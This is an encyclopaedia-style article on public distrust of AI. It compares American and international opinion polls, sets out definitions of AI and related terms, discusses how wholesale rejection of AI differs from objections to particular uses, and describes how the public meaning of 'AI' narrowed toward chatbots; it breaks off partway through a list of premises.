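# Public distrust of AI and the backlash against the technology as a whole

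## What "AI" covers and where public opinion stands

Public distrust of artificial intelligence (AI) is a widespread low opinion of the technology as a whole. A person's general attitude is their overall opinion of AI, as distinct from their opinion of a particular use, such as in medicine or hiring. Most of the polls that make headlines measure general attitudes. In the United States, about half of adults have told pollsters every year since 2023 that the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, and only about one in ten have said they are more excited than concerned. In many other countries the balance is more favourable.

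A backlash is organised or visible action against a technology that was already spreading, and the United States has one too. Much of it concerns data centres, the large buildings full of computers on which companies train and run AI systems. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), big majorities of voters in the November exit polls opposed building them in their own community. But a person can object to a data centre because of its noise or its effect on her electricity bill and have no view of AI, so such results are a poor substitute for asking people directly about AI.

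### The terms

"Artificial intelligence" has been the name of a research field since the 1950s. Researchers in the field try to get computers to do things that people need intelligence to do, and their work includes programs that don't learn. For example, the route planner in a car finds the quickest way home using a search procedure that engineers wrote out step by step. It is AI in the textbook sense, though few drivers would call it that.

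Machine learning is the part of AI in which software learns patterns from data instead of following hand-written rules. To build a spam filter, for example, engineers give a program many messages that people have already marked as spam or wanted, and the program adjusts its internal numbers until its guesses mostly agree with the marks. The filter outputs a label or a score, and much of machine learning similarly sorts, ranks, recognises or predicts.

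A generative model is a machine-learning system that produces new text, images, sound, code or molecules. Some photo apps, for example, use one to erase a stranger from a beach and fill the gap with plausible sand. A language model is a generative model for text. It learns from a very large body of writing to predict which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next, and it writes a passage by repeating that prediction. An e-mail program that offers to finish a sentence uses a small language model. A chatbot is a commercial product, such as ChatGPT, that lets people converse with a generative language model. The company trains the model further to answer questions and follow instructions, then adds a conversation window, rules of use, a price and a brand.

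Language models are a type of generative model, generative models are a type of machine learning, and machine learning is a branch of AI. A chatbot is a product built on a language model, so someone can dislike the product or its owner without objecting to the model. Machine learning also includes systems that generate nothing, such as spam filters, and generative models include systems that propose molecules for new drugs and need not hold a conversation.

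Many American households have AI that isn't a chatbot. *Americans and AI 2026*, a study by Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) for the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, found that 35% of American adults have a smart speaker, 18% a doorbell with AI features and 11% a thermostat with AI features. Pollsters therefore have to decide how much to explain about what AI includes before they ask for an opinion. When Pew first asked its main question in 2021, it told people that AI programs learn tasks humans typically do, "for instance recognizing speech or pictures". Gallup, another polling company, tested descriptions of AI for the survey it runs in more than 140 countries. *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, by Lau and Nugroho, describes trial interviews with 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Most of them took "AI" to mean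 chatbots, and an abstract definition confused them. Gallup settled on a list of common uses (writing text, creating images, audio and video, answering questions) with the names of tools that people in each country would know. By the definitions above, this list describes generative models and chatbots, so people who answer Gallup's survey are giving an opinion of those, even if it is reported as an opinion of AI.

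### Why the polls give different numbers

In good surveys of Americans from 2026, the share with a positive view of AI ranges from 9% to about half. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five of these surveys to see how much of that range comes from the questions. All five use probability samples, which means that the pollster picks people at random from telephone numbers or postal addresses instead of letting them volunteer. Roser left out polls from opt-in online panels, which anyone can join, and gives an example of how they can go wrong. One such poll found that a fifth of US adults under 30 agreed with a statement calling the Holocaust a myth, but only 3% did so when Pew put the question to its own randomly recruited panel.

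Polls on AI ask people to weigh different things. Pew asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both; McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report the answers of 3,488 adults from June. In February, Pew asked 5,119 adults whether AI's impact over the next 20 years would be positive or negative, for society and for them personally. The September survey in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked whether AI will do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives. In October, Ipsos asked 2,545 adults, for ABC News and *The Washington Post*, whether AI is good or bad for society and for themselves; ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports the results. Navigator Research's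 *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) reports whether people view AI favourably, the same question pollsters ask about politicians.

| Survey (US adults, 2026) | What people judged | Negative % | Positive % | Everyone else % | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pew, 22–28 June | Concern against excitement | 52 | 9 | 39 | McClain and Park |
| Pew, 17–23 February | Impact on society over 20 years | 40 | 16 | 44 | Gottfried and colleagues |
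| Pew, 17–23 February | Impact on them personally | 31 | 23 | 46 | Gottfried and colleagues |
| Quinnipiac, released 30 September | Harm against good in daily life | 53 | 34 | 13 | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Ipsos, 9–13 October | Bad or good for society | 57 | 42 | 1 | ABC News |
| Ipsos, 9–13 October | Bad or good for them personally | 49 | 50 | 1 | ABC News |
| Navigator, 1–5 October | Unfavourable or favourable view | 45 | 46 | 9 | Navigator Research |

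Much of the spread between polls comes from the middle answer. In June, 37% of Pew's respondents chose "equally concerned and excited". In the Ipsos poll almost everybody picked a side, and many evidently picked the favourable one. Among only the people who picked a side, the negative share is 85% in Pew's June survey, 71% in its February forecast for society, 61% for Quinnipiac and 58% for Ipsos on society. The questions also differ in other ways, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that people who prefer a middle answer are considerably less hostile to AI than people who pick a side without being pushed to. Ipsos also measured how strongly people felt, and found that 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good".

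People also judge AI more favorably when the question is about themselves. The gap appears in both the Pew forecast and the Ipsos poll, and in the Ipsos poll it is wide enough to turn a clear negative majority into a tie. A person can consistently hold both views. One British participant in Gallup's trial interviews said, "I am not so worried for myself", and then expressed worry about jobs for people early in their careers.

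Pew's 52% is the share of Americans who feel more concerned than excited about AI, which is different from the share who think AI is bad. A patient can be far more worried than excited about an operation and still want it. Quinnipiac and Ipsos came closer to asking whether people think AI is bad, and their figures were similar, at 53% and 57%.

The other two surveys in Roser's comparison are from Gallup with Bentley University (3,270 adults, 4–11 May), where 9% were positive, and from the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania (1,320 adults, 16 June to 19 July). In all five, negative views outnumber positive ones. Navigator's results fit this pattern less well. It found views of AI to be 42% favourable and 51% unfavourable in September, then 46% and 45% a month later. The net figure rose ten points, more than any change in Pew's yearly series since 2023, but another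 poll or two is needed before treating this as a turn in opinion. The question may also matter, because someone who likes the chatbot on her phone can sincerely call her view of AI favourable and still expect it to harm the country.

Questions about pace get the most lopsided answers. In February, 63% of Americans told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly and 2% that it was advancing too slowly. The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research got 64% for "too fast" in October, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). People who give that answer may still want AI, only later. When Quinnipiac University Poll offered four courses for AI companies, 47% chose to slow down and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports the same preference for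 slowing over stopping, alongside optimism about scientific advances. Trust questions differ because they concern the people in charge, and 74% of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

### Opinion and use in the United States since 2021

Pew has asked its concern-and-excitement question every year since 2021, so it is the best available record of how opinion has changed. The table shows the answers alongside the share of adults who told Pew they use ChatGPT, which was released in 2022.

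| Year | More concerned % | Equally both % | More excited % | Use ChatGPT % |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 | – |
| 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 | – |
| 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 | 18 |
| 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 | 23 |
| 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 | 34 |
| 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 | 44 |

Over the period the table covers, use of AI rose while public opinion of it worsened. The ratio of concerned to excited people went from about two to one to more than five to one. The share of adults who use any chatbot rose from 33% in the summer of 2024 to 49% in February 2026, and about a quarter of adults now use one daily.

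The two changes did not happen at the same time. Concern rose by 14 points between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when fewer than one American in five had used ChatGPT. It has since stayed within two points of that level, while use of ChatGPT has more than doubled. Most of the rise in concern therefore came before ChatGPT was widely used, and the open question is why so much use afterwards did so little to reverse it. Adults under 30 are an exception. Their concern has risen from 31% to 55%, including eight points in the last year, as McClain and Park show. Quinnipiac's shorter series is flat, like Pew's total. In its March telephone survey of 1,397 adults, 55% expected more harm than good and 34% more good than harm, compared with 53% and 34% in September.

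Pew changed how it asked the questions behind both columns of its table. Before 2026, it asked about ChatGPT only among people who had heard of it, and in slightly different words. The change in the opinion series matters more here. People in 2021 heard about speech and picture recognition before they answered, while people in 2026 heard only the name "artificial intelligence (AI)". Pew treats the results as one trend, which seems fair, but some unknown part of the shift between 2021 and 2026 may have occurred because the question brought different things to mind.

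### Other countries

In September 2026, Pew and Gallup published surveys of 37 countries five days apart, with nearly opposite headlines. Pew's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) stressed pessimism about work and inequality. According to TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026), 37% of adults in the median country were more concerned than excited, 41% were equally both, and Israel was the only place where excitement led. Gallup's *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reported more optimism than concern. Positive feelings outnumbered negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries, and in 25 of them majorities of the adults who had heard of AI expected it to improve their daily lives, according to *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026).

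The surveys may cover different countries, but the difference in their questions could alone explain most of the gap between Gallup's and Pew's results. Gallup had tested a question much like Pew's, asking whether AI made people "more hopeful or more worried", but people in the trial interviews resisted it. One Indian participant described herself as "70% hopeful and 30% worried", and others felt pride, unease and fear in the same conversation. Lau and Nugroho explain that Gallup therefore switched to separate yes-or-no questions about each feeling for its 2026 world survey. The survey also skips the attitude questions for people who have not heard of AI. If the 37-country results come from that questionnaire, as the timing suggests, Gallup counts a person who is both happy and worried about AI under both feelings. Pew makes that person choose one or puts them in the middle. The same country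 can then be mostly positive in Gallup's survey and more concerned than excited in Pew's.

Other international data fit this reading. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of the university's yearly AI Index, reports that the worldwide share of people who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55% to 59% between 2024 and 2025. The share who felt nervous about these products also rose, to 52%. Nervousness increased most in India, by 14 points, and excitement there rose slightly too.

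People in rich countries are generally more worried about AI. Indonesia and China are among the most optimistic countries in the Stanford data, while Diego-Rosell reports that Gallup found high levels of worry in Western countries. In the US, 71% of people expect AI to lead to fewer jobs, compared with a median of 46% across the countries Pew surveyed. Only South Koreans and Australians, at 76%, are more likely to expect this. It is harder to tell whether opinion is worsening worldwide. *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that a median of 34% of people across 25 countries were more concerned than excited. The 2026 median was 37%, but that survey covered more countries, which could easily account for the three-point difference.

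National averages can also exaggerate how much nationality matters. Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro (2026), in *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence*, analysed 2024 data from 29 countries in the International Social Survey Programme, a long-running academic collaboration. The questions were specific, covering job losses, riding in a driverless car and being operated on by a robot. Differences between countries accounted for only about 5 to 7% of the variation in attitudes, and the rest was among people living in the same country. Pessimism on one question also did not reliably carry over to others. South Koreans, who are near the top of Pew's list for expecting job losses, were, along with the Japanese, consistently more comfortable than others with driverless cars and robotic surgery. Bautista and colleagues cite results like these to warn against asking only whether people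 favour "AI", since the same person may welcome software that helps a surgeon but refuse to ride in a driverless car.

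## Rejecting AI as a whole versus objecting to particular uses

Someone who says she is "against AI" may object to the technology however people use it, or she may have specific complaints, such as fake photographs, layoffs and AI-written student essays. Wholesale rejection is a negative general attitude that holds across uses and does not depend on the harms of each one. Specific complaints can be just as heated, but each depends on a particular use. If schools solved the problem of AI-written essays, that would remove one specific complaint but would barely change the attitude of someone who rejects AI as a whole.

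Other attitudes, such as caution about the pace of AI or a lack of interest in it, can look like rejection in a poll. About half of American adults don't use a chatbot, and some of them have no need for one. Asking non-users whether they mind other people using chatbots would usually separate those who are uninterested from those who are opposed.

Distrust is harder to separate because people use the word loosely for any bad feeling about AI. Strictly, to distrust something is to expect it to let you down. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) treats trust and acceptance as distinct, and everyday examples support the distinction. A driver may use her satnav every day while half expecting it to send her the wrong way, and a protester may oppose face-recognition cameras because she expects them to work.

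### How to recognise wholesale rejection

One way to test whether a person rejects AI as a whole is to ask about uses that have little in common, such as forecasting the weather, marking exams, ordering groceries and designing drugs. Someone who objects to all of them may have a separate reason for each, but this becomes less likely as the list grows longer and more varied.

Another way to tell whether someone rejects AI as a whole is to ask whether she would still object without the harm she names. If she objects to image generators because companies trained them on artists' work without permission, would she still object if every artist had agreed and been paid? People often have more than one reason, so a "yes" means little until the other reasons are removed too. She may also refuse to accept the supposition. "They would never really pay" expresses distrust but doesn't show what she would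 think if they did. Some harms are common to many uses. A person who opposes all AI because she thinks the same few companies profit from it has a very broad objection, but it might disappear if a public library ran the software.

The remaining test is to describe the same software to one group as "AI" and to another without that word, then compare their opinions. A difference wouldn't prove prejudice, since the label can be a reasonable clue to how a product works or who made it. But if people also reject every use of AI, and keep rejecting it after the harms are gone, a difference would be strong evidence that they are judging the category. Few people will fit this pattern exactly, so wholesale rejection is better treated as a matter of degree.

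Someone who denounces AI online may still rely on a spam filter and a map app. This doesn't discredit her objection, because the filter came with her e-mail account and using a thing is not the same as approving of it. Koenig (2025), in *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence*, separates accepting a technology as a user from accepting its adoption by society, and this person could do one without the other. She may also not think of either product as AI. If a friend tells her that the filter is machine learning and she replies that she didn't mean that sort of thing, she objects to only some of what the word "AI" covers, and her position may be consistent. If she starts to dislike the filter, she is judging it by its label.

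A person who opposes only AI art isn't rejecting AI as a whole, however strongly she feels. If she would still object after every artist had been paid, she is objecting on principle, but the principle is about art. Her objection may also have nothing to do with danger. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Brauner and four colleagues had 1,100 people in Germany rate short statements about what AI might do in the next decade. Respondents rated the statement that AI will create valuable art among the least risky and also among the least useful.

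Someone who uses a chatbot but fights a data centre near her home is easy to accuse of hypocrisy. Whether the accusation is fair depends on which other buildings she would oppose. If she would fight an equally noisy factory that used as much electricity, but wouldn't mind the data centre in a distant industrial estate, her objection is local and has little to do with AI. If she would accept a data centre for hospital records but oppose an identical one for training AI, AI is part of her reason.

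### How much people distinguish between uses

Americans' support for AI varies widely by use. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports a Pew survey of 5,023 adults from June 2025. Large majorities would give AI at least a small role in forecasting the weather (74%), catching financial criminals (70%) or people who cheat on government benefits (70%), and developing new drugs (66%). Fewer would give it one in identifying crime suspects (61%) or giving people mental health support (46%), and 73% wanted it to play no role in advising people about their faith in God. Axios' *Most Americans don't want AI doing everything* (2025) adds that 66% wanted AI to play no role in judging whether two people could fall in love, and 60% wanted it to play none in decisions about how to govern the country.

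Assuming that everyone answered both questions, at least 47% of adults accepted AI in weather forecasting but refused it in matters of faith, because the 74% who did the first and the 73% who did the second add up to 147%. In the same survey, 50% were more concerned than excited about AI. By the same arithmetic, at least 24% of adults were more concerned than excited and still wanted AI to help forecast the weather. That is about half of the concerned group, and the true share could be much higher. At most 26% of adults would refuse AI in every one of these uses, and that figure includes anyone who was unsure about the weather.

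However, wanting AI to play "at least a small role" can reflect only weak support. No more than about a third of adults wanted it to play a big role in any one use, and 57% rated its risks to society as high, while 25% rated its benefits as high. The survey therefore shows that many worried people accept some uses of AI, but not that they are enthusiastic about them.

People's acceptance of AI seems to depend more on whether the work looks like data analysis or like something personal than on how serious a mistake would be. More people accepted AI for forecasting the weather and identifying suspects than for matchmaking, even though a wrong forecast can be deadly and a wrongly identified suspect can go to prison. *Tool, Threat, Tutor, Talk, and Trend* reports a similar split found by Schepman and Rodway, who built a widely used questionnaire on general attitudes to AI. Their participants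 liked AI in fields that use big data, such as astronomy and pharmacology, and disliked it in tasks that call for human judgement, such as psychological counselling.

### Rating 100 uses

In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain such differences with a much longer list. They described 100 things people might do with AI, half in private life and half in organisations. Twenty of these concern how people treat an AI system, such as thanking it or shutting it down, rather than how they use it. The 589 American participants matched the population in sex, age and political affiliation. Each participant saw 12 items drawn at random from either the personal or the organisational half, so about 71 people saw each item.

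For each item, participants ticked any of five qualities that applied: risky, creates benefit to someone, dishonest, unnatural, and reduces accountability. The researchers had picked these from 12 candidates after a pilot survey of 120 people. Participants then rated how acceptable the item was from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable), with 4 as neutral. The table gives the average rating for eight items and the percentage of people who ticked each quality.

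| Use of AI | Acceptability (1–7) | Risky % | Beneficial % | Dishonest % | Unnatural % | Less accountable % |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Managing and ordering groceries | 5.74 | 16 | 80 | 0 | 6 | 20 |
| Detecting financial fraud | 5.60 | 33 | 67 | 3 | 17 | 21 |
| Drug discovery | 4.89 | 42 | 57 | 11 | 14 | 29 |
| Driving a car with nobody on board | 3.43 | 94 | 35 | 3 | 28 | 38 |
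| Making a dating profile more attractive | 3.23 | 19 | 48 | 84 | 35 | 35 |
| Hiring without human review | 2.73 | 64 | 45 | 27 | 51 | 68 |
| Romantic relationship with a robot | 1.89 | 42 | 11 | 26 | 97 | 12 |
| Deciding to launch nuclear bombs | 1.31 | 94 | 8 | 38 | 62 | 64 |

Perceived risk alone explains little of the difference in how acceptable people found these uses. As many people called the driverless car risky as the nuclear decision, but the car scored two points higher on acceptability. Few people thought the improved dating profile was risky, yet it still scored on the unacceptable side of the scale, apparently because 84% thought it was dishonest.

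Eriksson and colleagues turned the idea into an equation. For the 40 personal uses, leaving out the items about how to treat AI, the best-fitting version is:

acceptability = 3.90 − 1.04 × risk + 2.72 × benefit − 1.16 × dishonesty − 1.59 × unnaturalness − 0.11 × reduced accountability

The equation uses the fraction of people who ticked each quality. It gives 5.79 for grocery orders, where the actual average was 5.74, and 1.91 for the romance with a robot, where the actual average was 1.89. In organisations, benefit counts for less, and dishonesty, unnaturalness and reduced accountability count for more.

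To test whether the equation worked on items it had not been fitted to, the researchers predicted the average acceptability of each of the 100 items from an equation based only on the other 99. The predictions accounted for 91.4% of the variation between items. Using risk and benefit alone, they accounted for 69.6%, so the other three qualities improved the predictions considerably.

Someone who already dislikes a use may tick "risky" and "unnatural" to justify herself, which would inflate the 91.4%. Eriksson and colleagues checked for this by measuring each quality separately among people who accepted an item and people who rejected it, then averaging the two groups. The qualities still predicted 46.6% of the variation. The two groups mostly agreed about which items were risky or dishonest, but much less about which were beneficial. The strict check probably removes some real influence along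 with the bias, so the five qualities seem to matter a lot, though perhaps less than 91.4% suggests.

### Why both levels can exist at once

The 91.4% figure is based on ratings averaged over people, which hides differences in their general attitudes to AI, so it doesn't show that people judge each use only on its merits. Suppose a tenth of the participants hated AI and rated everything two points lower than they otherwise would. Because each person saw a random set of items, every item's average would fall by about 0.2. The order of the items and the distances between them would hardly change, and the five qualities would predict the averages about as well as before.

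*Mapping acceptance* (Brauner, 2024) explains that researchers can read such data in two directions. If each row of a table is a person and each column a use, the column averages describe the uses and the row averages describe the people. A single rating then has four parts: the overall average, how favorably that person tends to rate uses, how favorably people tend to rate that use, and a remainder that reflects the person's particular view of that use and chance. The 91.4% applies only to differences between the uses' average ratings. In the study of 100 items, differences between items accounted for 36.7% of the variation in single ratings. Multiplying the two figures suggests that the five qualities, averaged over people, explain about a third of the variation in single ratings.

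The other 63.3% includes personal quirks and chance as well as general attitude. *Why (not) use AI?* (2025) illustrates how widely people can differ over a single use. The least acceptable professional use in the study, an AI elementary school teacher, averaged −0.24 on whether anyone should develop it. The standard deviation (roughly, how far a typical answer lies from the average) was 0.98, about four times the average's distance from zero.

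Evidence suggests that people disagree partly because they lean for or against AI in general. Eriksson and colleagues scored each participant by how far their ratings were above or below the average for the 12 items they saw. People with more experience of AI had somewhat higher scores, with a correlation of 0.22, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If the scores were only noise, they wouldn't be related to experience. In the German survey, similarly, a person's average opinion across 15 statements was related to their age and to how ready they felt to use AI. These relationships are weak, and some people may tend to give high or low ratings whatever they are asked about.

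A stronger relationship appears when researchers measure the general attitude directly. *Who Wants to Have an AI Therapist?* compares more than 1,600 clinicians, patients and members of the public. After allowing for group membership, positive general attitudes to AI accounted for about 19% of the remaining variation in acceptance of therapy chatbots. With those attitudes taken into account, the groups no longer differed significantly. The influence could run the other way, since people may form their opinion of AI from their opinion of chatbots. Most of the variation remained unexplained, so a person's general attitude helps predict her view of one use but is far from enough on its own. The single-factor result across four applications in *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* also points to a general attitude.

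A person's leaning can therefore raise or lower all her ratings, while the qualities of each use determine how she ranks them. Someone who rated everything one point below the American average would still accept AI for groceries and fraud detection, but her rating for drug discovery would fall to 3.89, just inside the unacceptable range. At two points below, even help with office e-mails, the best-rated practical use, would fall to 3.88. She would then reject every listed use of AI but still rank office e-mails far above nuclear weapons. She would pass the test of rejecting unrelated uses, but only removing the harms or calling the technology something else could show whether she was rejecting AI as such.

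General leanings can also shift over time. Baumann and colleagues surveyed 1,514 Swiss adults in early 2022 and 1,488 in the summer of 2023, before and after the release of ChatGPT, about using AI for seven kinds of decision. The share of answers calling AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23% to 30%, and the share preferring that humans decide alone rose from 18% to 26%. Acceptance fell significantly for four of the seven kinds of decision, as it would if general attitudes had become more negative, but the other three show that the particular use still mattered. Much else happened in those 17 months, so the timing doesn't prove that ChatGPT was the cause. A change in what Swiss people understood by "AI" is a less likely explanation than in Pew's series, because Baumann and colleagues defined it before asking for opinions, as software that learns from data and can then make decisions or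 predictions.

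## What people have in mind when they hear "AI"

Baumann and colleagues told their Swiss respondents what to count as AI, with examples including Alexa, self-driving cars and Amazon's recommendations. Most pollsters just say "AI" and let people decide what it means. In February 2026 Pew asked Americans for the first time what they take it to mean, by having 5,119 adults name "the first type of artificial intelligence (AI) that comes to mind". *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that chatbots were by far the most common answer, named by about three in ten, either in general or by brand.

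In the list Gottfried and colleagues published, 29% of people named chatbots, 8% robots or science fiction, 7% images and videos, and 6% generative AI or language models. Another 4% gave a negative opinion instead of a type of AI. Medicine came to mind first for 1%, and driverless cars for fewer than 0.5%. Chatbots, images and videos, and generative AI together account for 42% of people, and well over half of those whose answers fitted a category, since about a quarter gave no answer or one that fitted nowhere. Pew asked this before it asked about chatbots, and it had dropped its old introduction about recognising speech and pictures, so the questionnaire did little to prompt people to think of chatbots.

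Robots may once have been more prominent in people's idea of AI. *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (2020) cites a British survey by Cave and colleagues suggesting that a quarter of the population conflated AI with robots. Kelley, Moessner and colleagues surveyed 10,005 people in eight countries for *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020) and found that "futuristic" was one of four main themes in how respondents felt about AI. These surveys differ too much from Pew's to show a trend, but "futuristic" seems the wrong word for AI now that half of American adults use a chatbot.

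The first example a person thinks of doesn't show everything they think a word covers. Most people asked to name a bird would say a robin or a sparrow, but they still know that a penguin is one. In *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes*, Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) asked 330 Americans to describe AI to a friend, which calls for a definition instead of an example. A clustering program sorted the descriptions into four groups. The largest, with 132 people, described a system that finds patterns in large amounts of information and makes predictions. Another 81 described something that imitates human behaviour, such as conversation or emotional support, 76 described a force that changes jobs and social norms, and 41 described an assistant that saves time.

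The most common definition is close to machine learning, but the most common example is a chatbot, and the same person could easily give both answers. Moreira and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and its users may know more about computers than Pew's respondents do. Nearly a quarter of the Prolific participants, 76 people, defined AI by its effects, so the word already had a social meaning for them before anyone asked whether they approved of it.

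### Metaphors for AI

Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked Americans for the best metaphor for how AI works. They collected 11,790 usable answers between May 2023 and August 2024, also through Prolific, and grouped them partly with software and partly by hand. Tools (a calculator, a Swiss Army knife) and brains were the most common, at 10% each, followed by search engines at 9% and assistants and robots at 8% each. About 27% of people compared AI to something or somebody they could consult (a search engine, assistant, library, teacher or friend), which fits a chatbot much better than a spam filter.

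Over those months people became more likely to compare AI to a teacher, friend or assistant, and less likely to compare it to a computer or search engine. Cheng and colleagues also had software score the wording, and found that the metaphors became warmer and more human but implied slightly less competence. Only 57 people compared AI to a thief, including one who wrote, "It's basically plagiarism".

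Those results look surprisingly positive, given that about half of Americans told Pew in the same period that they were more concerned than excited about AI. Much of the difference probably comes from the question itself. Someone who thinks AI works like a helpful assistant can also think it will leave her daughter without a job, but she has little chance to say so when asked how AI works.

### What people think a chatbot does

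In an August 2025 survey of 2,301 American adults, nearly half thought a chatbot looks up its answers in a database, a finding that has been widely repeated. The Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, and Tavern Research conducted the survey. Their own analysis focused on attitudes, but they published the data, and the blog post *How do people think AI works?* (2026) analysed the questions about people's knowledge of AI.

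Most respondents (86%) knew that chatbots write and answer questions with text, but only 28% correctly said that a chatbot answers by guessing which words should come next from patterns it has learned. Regular users did no better, at 27%. Of all respondents, 45% said a chatbot looks up the exact answer in a database, 21% said it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% said a human writes each answer.

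Some of the 45% deserve partial credit. Many chatbots now search the web before they answer, so a user may have watched one look something up, and "guessing" is an unflattering word for a process that often gives the right answer. But only 39% of the same people said that AI learns to write by reading huge amounts of text, while 33% said that programmers wrote down rules for how to write.

The mistaken belief that programmers wrote the rules an AI follows matters for any argument about machine learning and generative models. A person who believes this doesn't have the idea of machine learning, so she hasn't confused one type of it with another.

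### Whether people recognise AI in everyday products

Many people can spot AI outside chatbots when a question gives them options. *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities* (Kennedy, Tyson and Saks, 2023) reports a Pew quiz that 11,004 adults took in December 2022, weeks after ChatGPT came out. Each of the six questions listed four products or functions, only one of which uses AI, and a "not sure" option. In one question, the correct answer was a fitness tracker that analyses sleep and exercise, and the other products were a thermometer, a home COVID-19 test and a pulse oximeter.

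| Use of AI in the quiz | Correct answers % |
| --- | --- |
| Fitness trackers that analyse exercise and sleep | 68 |
| Customer service chatbots | 65 |
| Product recommendations based on past purchases | 64 |
| Security cameras that recognise faces | 62 |
| Personalised music playlists | 57 |
| E-mail services that sort out spam | 51 |

People recognised AI in fitness trackers, shopping recommendations and face recognition about as well as in customer service chatbots. On average they got 3.7 of the six questions right, and 30% got all six. Some will have guessed, and multiple-choice questions are easier than open ones, but most Americans evidently had some idea that AI did more than hold conversations.

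People rarely connect AI with their own lives unless someone prompts them. Gallup (2025) surveyed 3,975 adults in late 2024, and 36% said they had used a product with AI in the past week. When Gallup asked separately about six common kinds of product, 99% had used at least one. The six included navigation and weather apps, according to beSpacific's *Americans Use AI in Everyday Products Without Realizing It*. Tech Brew's *Many Americans may not be aware they're using AI* (2025) reports the first result backwards, giving 64% as the share who knew they had used AI.

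The 64% who said no in Gallup's survey weren't all mistaken, though the result is often quoted as proof of ignorance. Semafor's *Most people don't know AI is backing their everyday apps* compares them to people who don't know every ingredient in a takeaway dinner, which is a fair comparison. Someone who follows a map app to the dentist has used a product with AI in it, but "I used AI today" would be an odd way to describe the trip.

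Estimates of how many people use AI without knowing it also depend on who decides which features count as AI. In a Samsung-funded survey of 2,000 Americans, 51% thought they used no AI on their phones, yet 86% used features on the survey's list daily, according to El.kz's *Nine in 10 Americans use AI on their phone* (2026). The list included automatic brightness, which a phone can manage with a light sensor and a simple rule. Samsung promotes its phones for their "Galaxy AI", so it benefits from a broad list.

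### How the word narrowed

American researchers John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon introduced the name "artificial intelligence" in 1955, in a proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. They wanted to find out whether a machine could simulate every aspect of intelligence, so the name described a goal without specifying a method. The field included conversational programs early on. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) describes ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a therapist by simple pattern matching and gave people an illusion of empathy even when they knew what it was.

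Over the next half century, people stopped using the name "AI" for much of the technology that worked. In the 1990s American banks began to use a neural network, a machine-learning system made of many simple connected units, to read the amounts on cheques. Customers thought of it as a cheque reader. Route planners and spam filters also lost the AI label. In what researchers call the "AI effect", people stop thinking of a job as one that needs intelligence once a program does it reliably. The field also had a poor reputation after it failed to live up to its promises in the 1980s, so many researchers preferred to say that they worked on machine learning or pattern recognition.

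The lists pollsters use to explain AI show how its public meaning has changed. In 2018 Gallup counted navigation apps, streaming services and smart home devices as AI products. The survey in *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) gave examples including translating languages, predicting Google searches, identifying people in photos and predicting who is at risk of disease. Gallup's 2026 world survey lists only generative uses. Gallup's two lists have almost nothing in common, though navigation apps and streaming services still use machine learning.

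Ghosh and colleagues argue that ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made conversation the standard form of AI in the public imagination, after decades in which AI had mostly worked inside specialised systems. Chatbot use has since grown. In a British government survey, *AI skills for life and work*, 72% of adults had used predictive text in the past month and 35% had used a generative chatbot. In the 2025/26 public engagement survey by DSIT, the UK's technology ministry, 56% had used AI that writes or speaks in reply to questions in the past three months, about the same as the 54% who had used digital assistants. The two surveys cover different lengths of time, so the rise is only approximate. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), chatbots and translation tools were the AI that the public used most, and more than half of respondents used each.

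Companies have helped tie the word "AI" to products that generate text and images. At its 2023 developer conference, Apple described new features as machine learning and largely avoided saying "AI". A year later it launched a set of writing and image tools as "Apple Intelligence", with the slogan "AI for the rest of us", while the spam filter on the same phone kept its old name. A customer who learned the word from advertisements and app icons would reasonably conclude that AI means software that writes e-mails and draws pictures.

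### Is the public confusing two things?

Conflation means treating different technologies, products or companies as one thing because they share a name. A common defence of AI blames conflation for much of the public's hostility. On this view, people are angry about chatbots and direct that anger at useful machine learning too, because both are called "AI". The argument depends on five premises.

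1. When people hear "AI", they think of generative chatbots.
2. They don't realise that AI also includes other machine learning.
3. Chatbots are what they dislike.
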